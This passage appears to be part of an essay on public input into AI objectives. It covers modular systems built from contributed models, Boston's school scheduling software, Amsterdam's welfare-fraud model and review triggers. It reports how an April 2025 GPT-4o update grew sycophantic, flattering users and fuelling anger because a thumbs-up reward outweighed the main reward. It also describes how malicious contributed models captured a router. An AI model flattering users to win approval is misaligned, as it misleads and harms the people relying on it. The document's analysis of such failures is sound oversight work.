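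Settings work well for matters that concern only the user, such as whether answers are blunt or gentle. They do nothing for stakeholders who aren't users. If an employer sets up a chatbot to screen job applicants, the employer controls the settings. Defaults also still matter, presumably because many people never change them, so someone has to choose them for everybody.

A community could instead agree on its own rules and train a model on them. Huang and colleagues' method could be used for this, and they recommend adapting the language and presentation to each community and spending more time on education where people have little experience of AI. This approach would suit a group with shared institutions, such as a health service or a school system. It would suit a country less well, since citizens may disagree with each other as much as with foreigners, and the government might cite "local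 values" to justify restricting what they can read. A community model would need the same hard rules against harming outsiders as any other model.

### Systems assembled from many people's models

Different groups could also contribute separate models to one system. For *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) contacted 236 researchers worldwide and collected 61 small language models that researchers had trained for their own purposes. They selected the 32 that performed best on a range of tasks and combined them in 14 ways. Some of these methods send each question to the most suitable model, some have the models read and improve each other's answers, and others merge the models' parameters.

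Across 15 tasks, the most successful combinations did up to 15% better, in relative terms, than the strongest single-developer models tested. One of those single-developer models had 2.4 times as many parameters as all 32 contributed models together. The researchers chose single-developer models from around 2024 to match the age of the contributed models, so the result doesn't show that such a combination could compete with the leading models of late 2026.

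The variety of the models seems to matter as well as their number. When the researchers kept the number at eight but drew the models from more varied sources, performance rose by 14% on average. The systems also did well on a test of recognising which values a situation involves and whether it supports or opposes them. The best scored 77%, compared with 54% to 56% for the large single models and 50.5% for always giving the most common answer. But a system can recognise many values without acting on any of them, so these scores are only indirect evidence that the systems represent people better.

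Contributors also seem to benefit. In a blind test on three of the contributors' own areas of interest, outside raters preferred the combined system's answer in 71% of comparisons and the answer from the contributor's model in 11%. The rest were ties.

This approach gives contributors new ways to capture the system. A method in which a language model picks which contributed model should answer lost up to 73% of its accuracy when two of the eight models were malicious, because it sent most questions to a malicious model. One person could also take over such a system by submitting many copies of the same model, much as a campaign can flood an open call with submissions. Methods that draw on all the models at once resisted both problems better.

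Feng and colleagues say they did not set up any collective governance. They assembled and ran the systems themselves, and contributors, all from academic labs, participated by agreeing to the use of an existing model. Model Swarms, one of the three best methods, adjusts the models' parameters to raise their scores on sample tasks. The researchers, not the contributors, chose those tasks and therefore decided what the whole system should be good at.

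Unlike survey participants, a contributor can withdraw their model, and the operator can rebuild the system without it. Nobody who voted in the Anthropic experiment could remove their vote from the trained model. One contributor out of 32 won't have much leverage, but a large group that threatened to leave together might. Feng and colleagues suggest that contributed models could also vote on decisions, as the participants' models did at the Pittsburgh food charity.

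### Objectives, or behaviour within them

A constitution is part of the objective in the strict sense, because it determines the reward. When Huang and colleagues replaced Anthropic's principles with the public's, they changed what the model was trained to maximise. They deliberately kept the rest the same, including the human ratings for helpfulness, the prompts and the amount of training, to isolate the effect of the principles. Anthropic therefore still chose the other parts of the objective and how much weight each part received.

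OpenAI's survey had less influence. Its best-documented result is a clearer statement of a rule that the company already had.

| Decision | Who makes it | Public input so far |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build and sell the model | Company | None in either project |
| How much the principles count beside other training goals | Company | None in either project |
| Hard rules | Company | OpenAI accepts proposals but is less likely to adopt them |
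| Principles for the judge | Company | The public wrote them for one experimental model |
| Defaults | Company | OpenAI's survey led to clarifications |
| Personal settings | User, within the company's rules | Direct choice |

Public input has mostly affected the lower rows, where a change is least likely to conflict with the company's interests. The two proposals that OpenAI refused or deferred would have loosened limits on its models, and neither would obviously have reduced its revenue. The survey therefore doesn't show what the company would do if the public asked for a change that would cost it money, such as a chatbot that encourages people to spend less time with it.

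OpenAI's Model Spec says the company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This is a promise about the objective itself, but OpenAI can rewrite it whenever its reviewers agree. If the company wanted to give the public real authority over an objective, it could start by committing not to weaken this promise without the consent of a randomly selected panel.

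## Testing the agreed objective and reopening it when it fails

The objective a panel agrees on is only a formula, and it can fail even if the panel has the authority to enforce it. The system that developers train on it may learn something the panel didn't intend, and a proxy that tracked the goal last year may drift away from it. Sometimes the system does exactly what people asked for, and they reject the result once they see how it affects them.

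### Tao's objection to Kasy

Tao largely accepts Kasy's view that conflicts over AI are mostly between people, but objects that people can know a system's objective without knowing what the system has learned. A network trained to predict exam results may rely on hidden proxies or chance correlations that nobody could guess from the objective. Publishing the network's parameters wouldn't help much, because millions or billions of numbers aren't an explanation a person can follow.

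Suppose most of a company's past recruits came from one university with a strong rowing team. A system trained to predict hires might give applicants points for rowing, and its predictions would be accurate as long as the company recruited there. The stakeholders who approved the objective did not agree to reward rowing, and they might not find out that the system does.

Kasy could reply that such errors are real but less common than disputes over the objective itself. Nobody has counted how often each occurs, but three well-documented failures give some idea, because in each case the owner had written down what it wanted.

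### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve several schools. About three-quarters of high school students started before 8, which is too early for most teenagers to get enough sleep, and a third of elementary pupils finished after 4, so some had to walk home in the dark. A team from MIT built software that chose start times for all the schools together while keeping bus costs down.

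The district consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 meetings and other outreach, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). It also surveyed parents and staff, who most often preferred a start between 8 and 8:30. Giving every school that slot would have cost far too much, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), so the software had to assign some schools other times.

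Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues (2020) report in *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* that the compromise would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, halved the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m., and saved $12 million a year. About 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old schedule, that was the most common slot only for white students, and just 39% of them had it.

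But the plan changed the times of 85% of schools, by a median of one hour. The School Committee approved it on 6 December 2017, and protests began when families saw what it meant for their own schools. Some elementary schools would move from 9:30 to 7:15, and a city councillor's office counted 17 that would move by two hours or more. According to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), the district pointed to 18 months of outreach, which parents called underwhelming. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. The district withdrew the plan on 22 December. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) quotes the superintendent's explanation to families that the plan had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

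The software had done what the district asked, but the district had given little priority to keeping existing start times, and a survey of preferred start times can't show how much a family minds a two-hour change. The Regulatory Review points out that the team could easily have rerun the program with more weight on stability, though the schedule would then have been less equal.

The measure of fairness was also flawed, because an equal share of good start times didn't mean an equal share of the disruption. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed the plan even though it gave Black students a larger share of the good start times. It argued that parents in low-wage jobs often can't rearrange their shifts around a school day that ends at 1:15 or 1:55, or pay for care afterwards.

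In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls signing an article against the new school times and then meeting the MIT team, who showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all the protesters were white, while only about 15% of families in the school system were white. Ito came to believe that most people would have judged the new schedule better overall if they had understood its purpose. That is plausible, but the district never tested it by showing the finished schedule to the families who stood to gain and asking what they thought.

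The district kept the team's bus routes, which save an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* notes that the committee's policy still lists measurable objectives for any future schedule.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted the people affected while it was still developing its system, and they told the city to stop. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would select which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and make unannounced home visits, and more than half of their investigations of applicants found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to select them more fairly than its caseworkers did, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

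In late 2021 the developers presented the model to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare. The following March the council concluded that the project should end. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate. According to the city's own account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the developers responded by removing variables that might discriminate, such as age. The city thus treated the council's objection to the whole project as advice on how to design the system.

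The city then had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following results for the first version of the model.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 530 | 346 |
| Flagged wrongly | 177 | 137 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, and unfair to Dutch applicants by the measure in the third. The city chose the measure in the second row because needless investigations harm the people investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. The choice was reasonable, but it was a moral judgment made by officials.

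To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse among cases that hadn't needed investigation. On earlier applications, most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, but the city hadn't tested for that.

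A pilot followed in 2023, with nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The city, however, concluded that the model seemed to beat the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. In November the alderman in charge of social affairs stopped the project because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate.

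"Inconclusive" was probably a fair description. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men, a relative gap of 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, almost one time in five. Detecting a real gap of that size four times out of five would take about 7,000 applications. The actual rates may have differed from these, but the pilot was clearly too small to answer the city's most important question. The pilot's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, which may have been roughly what the pilot needed.

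Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, makes the strongest case against stopping. The city went back to its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Anyone who rejects a model for bias should apply the same test to whatever replaces it. But it would be unfair to accuse the Participation Council of a double standard. Council member Anke van der Vliet says it had always considered the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that don't keep up with the cost of living.

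Amsterdam is good evidence for Tao's objection and suggests that the problem goes further than Tao claims. Smart Check's developers deliberately used a kind of model whose scores people can trace back to its 15 inputs. They knew the objective, the inputs and the definition of fairness, and the results still surprised them. Even when people understand how a model scores an application, they can't tell from that which of next year's applicants it will treat wrongly.

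### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the stated goal was not in dispute.

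OpenAI's fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to how training combines several rewards. Developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This reward and other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on thumbs feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9.

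| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The winner changes when the thumbs signal makes up a third of the total. Below that share, a developer who tests the new signal will see no harm, but a second small change could then produce a different winner.

The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users. By Sunday 27 April it could see the mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

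This failure suggests that more public input won't necessarily fix an objective. A thumbs-up is a simple way to elicit preferences, and far more people could give one than could join any panel. But users were rating single answers, and someone who enjoys a compliment today may not want an adviser who always agrees with them, so collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

### Was the objective the problem?

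Boston fits Kasy's view well. Families wanted different things, and the software made the conflict visible, but improving the software would not have removed it. Amsterdam fits both views, since the council rejected the purpose of the system and the developers lost control of its behaviour. The ChatGPT update fits Kasy's view least, because OpenAI reversed the change within days and nobody publicly defended flattery as a goal. Still, a company has a commercial reason to please its users, which may have made the good test results easier to believe.

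These three cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show which kind of failure is more common. They do suggest that the problem Tao raises limits what people can achieve by disclosing an objective more than it limits participation. People can count how many individuals a network wrongly flags without understanding the network. Stakeholders who can't inspect how a system works internally can still insist on seeing its results before and after they approve it.

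### Predicted results for named groups

The first step is to show people how the objective would affect them before anyone votes. Averages aren't enough for this, so in Boston the forecast should have covered families with children at two schools, parents who work fixed shifts, and the schools facing the largest change. The last of these matters most, because people who lose two hours are more likely to organise than people who gain twenty minutes.

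Two members of the Boston team and a new colleague applied this lesson in San Francisco. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes their software, which let officials explore possible schedules for all 133 of the city's schools. The software simplified the bus calculations to produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. UVA Darden reports that officials ticked boxes in a spreadsheet to add constraints and could compare cost, community preferences and disruption to existing routines. The district adopted new times in 2021 and saved about $5.5 million a year. In a survey the following year, a majority of the elementary school families and staff who responded approved of the changes, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

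San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A new state law required later start times, and remote schooling during the pandemic had already disrupted most routines. Officials rather than parents used the tool, so the case is only suggestive evidence that showing people the results wins their support. *Optimization Meets Participation* describes a similar method for drawing school zones, in which stakeholders themselves look at possible maps, revise their goals and constraints, and get new maps.

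This step has failed if people learn their own result only after the vote. It has probably also failed if participants see the predictions and change nothing, since few groups get every limit right on the first try.

### A pilot that could end in "no"

Predictions come from old data, so the next step is to try the system on a limited number of real cases. The organiser should decide beforehand what result would stop the project, how many cases are needed to detect it, and what to compare it with. Amsterdam had goals for its pilot but too few cases. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, which left nothing to compare it with. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers working without the model would have provided a comparison, but it would have halved the number that tested the model.

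The pilot also has to measure something that the objective doesn't. OpenAI ran a trial with real users, but the trial relied partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to the training, so a system that had learned to please people would naturally do well.

Some decisions are hard to pilot because people reorganise their lives around them. A developer can restore a chatbot's old version in a day, but a parent who has changed jobs to fit new school hours can't reverse that as quickly. A district could start with a few volunteer schools, or limit how much any school's start time changes in a year. Michelle Wu, then president of Boston's city council, suggested a maximum of one hour. Under that limit, a two-hour change would take two years, and the district would need a workable set of bus routes for each year's schedule.

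The clearest sign of a failed pilot is that nobody can say afterward whether the new system did better than the old one. Another sign is that the owner finds a reason to continue regardless of the result.

### Publishing measures of what the objective leaves out

A goal left out of the objective can decline while the score improves, as with the clinic that dropped its home visits. Each omitted goal therefore needs its own published figure, even a crude one. Boston could have reported how many schools' start times would move by more than an hour, and Amsterdam could have reported how often the model wrongly flagged parents. After the ChatGPT update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its checks before each release.

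Owners are sometimes right to add a useful measure to the objective, but they can then no longer use it as an independent check, because training will raise it by whatever means are available. A group can keep an independent check on each important goal by leaving at least one measure of it out of training, such as occasional long interviews with a few users.

If complaints increase and none of the published figures move, the figures measure the wrong things. OpenAI's testers faced this problem when they sensed something wrong that no test could detect. The company has since promised to block a release because of such judgements even when the numbers look good. Outsiders can check whether it keeps this promise only if it publishes the cases in which it blocks a release for this reason.

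### Triggers for a review

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that reopens the objective without anyone having to persuade the others. For a model like Smart Check, a group might choose the following triggers, substituting its own numbers.

| Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|
| The rate of wrongful flags differs between two groups by more than 20% for two months in a row | An outside auditor reports within 30 days |
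| 100 applicants sign a complaint about the same rule | The panel hears them at its next meeting |
| The developer changes the proxy, the weights or the source of the training data | A new pilot before the change takes effect |
| Six months after launch, then every two years | The panel reviews the objective whether or not anything has gone wrong |

The first trigger requires a measure to cross its limit two months in a row, to reduce false alarms. Suppose an auditor checks ten independent measures every month, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by luck. At least one will do so in 40% of months (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and people will soon stop paying attention. Requiring two crossings in a row reduces this to about 2.5%. It also delays the review by a month, which is too long for a serious danger, so a few measures should trigger a review the first time they cross their limits.

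The third trigger would have covered the ChatGPT update, which OpenAI had expected to be subtle and didn't announce in advance. The company now concludes that no launch is small. The early date in the fourth trigger is useful because many faults appear quickly. The lung score, for example, needed a correction for blood groups within months.

Triggers for reopening the objective can fail by going off so often that the owner treats them as routine, or by not going off even when the people affected have gone to the newspapers or to court.

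### Who may call a review

In all three cases, the people who noticed the problem could not make anyone act. The Participation Council could only advise, and it has not existed since 2024. OpenAI's testers reported their doubts, and the company overruled them. Boston's parents had no formal way to contest the new times, so they filled a meeting and found a councillor who threatened to vote against the school budget.

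At least three parties besides the owner should be able to call a review: an outside auditor, a set number of the people affected, and the staff who test or run the system. Staff who use this power need protection from their employer. The Regulatory Review also suggests giving individuals a tool that calculates how a change for one person or neighbourhood would affect everyone else. A parent who asked for a later school start could then see what it would cost and which other schools would have to change their start times.

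One group can also capture the power to call a review. If Boston's protesters had called one, families who were content with the new times might have lost them by not turning up. Calling a review should therefore reopen the question without deciding it, and the reviewers should contact a random sample of everyone affected, including people who haven't complained. If only the owner or one well-organised group ever calls a review, the rules for calling one need to change.

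The mandate should also specify what happens during a review. Restoring the previous arrangement is the obvious choice, and it worked well for ChatGPT. But in Amsterdam it meant returning to caseworkers who had their own biases, and in Boston it meant that most high school students still started school before 8 a.m. Reviewers should judge the fallback by the same standards as the suspended system, because it may be worse for some of the people affected.
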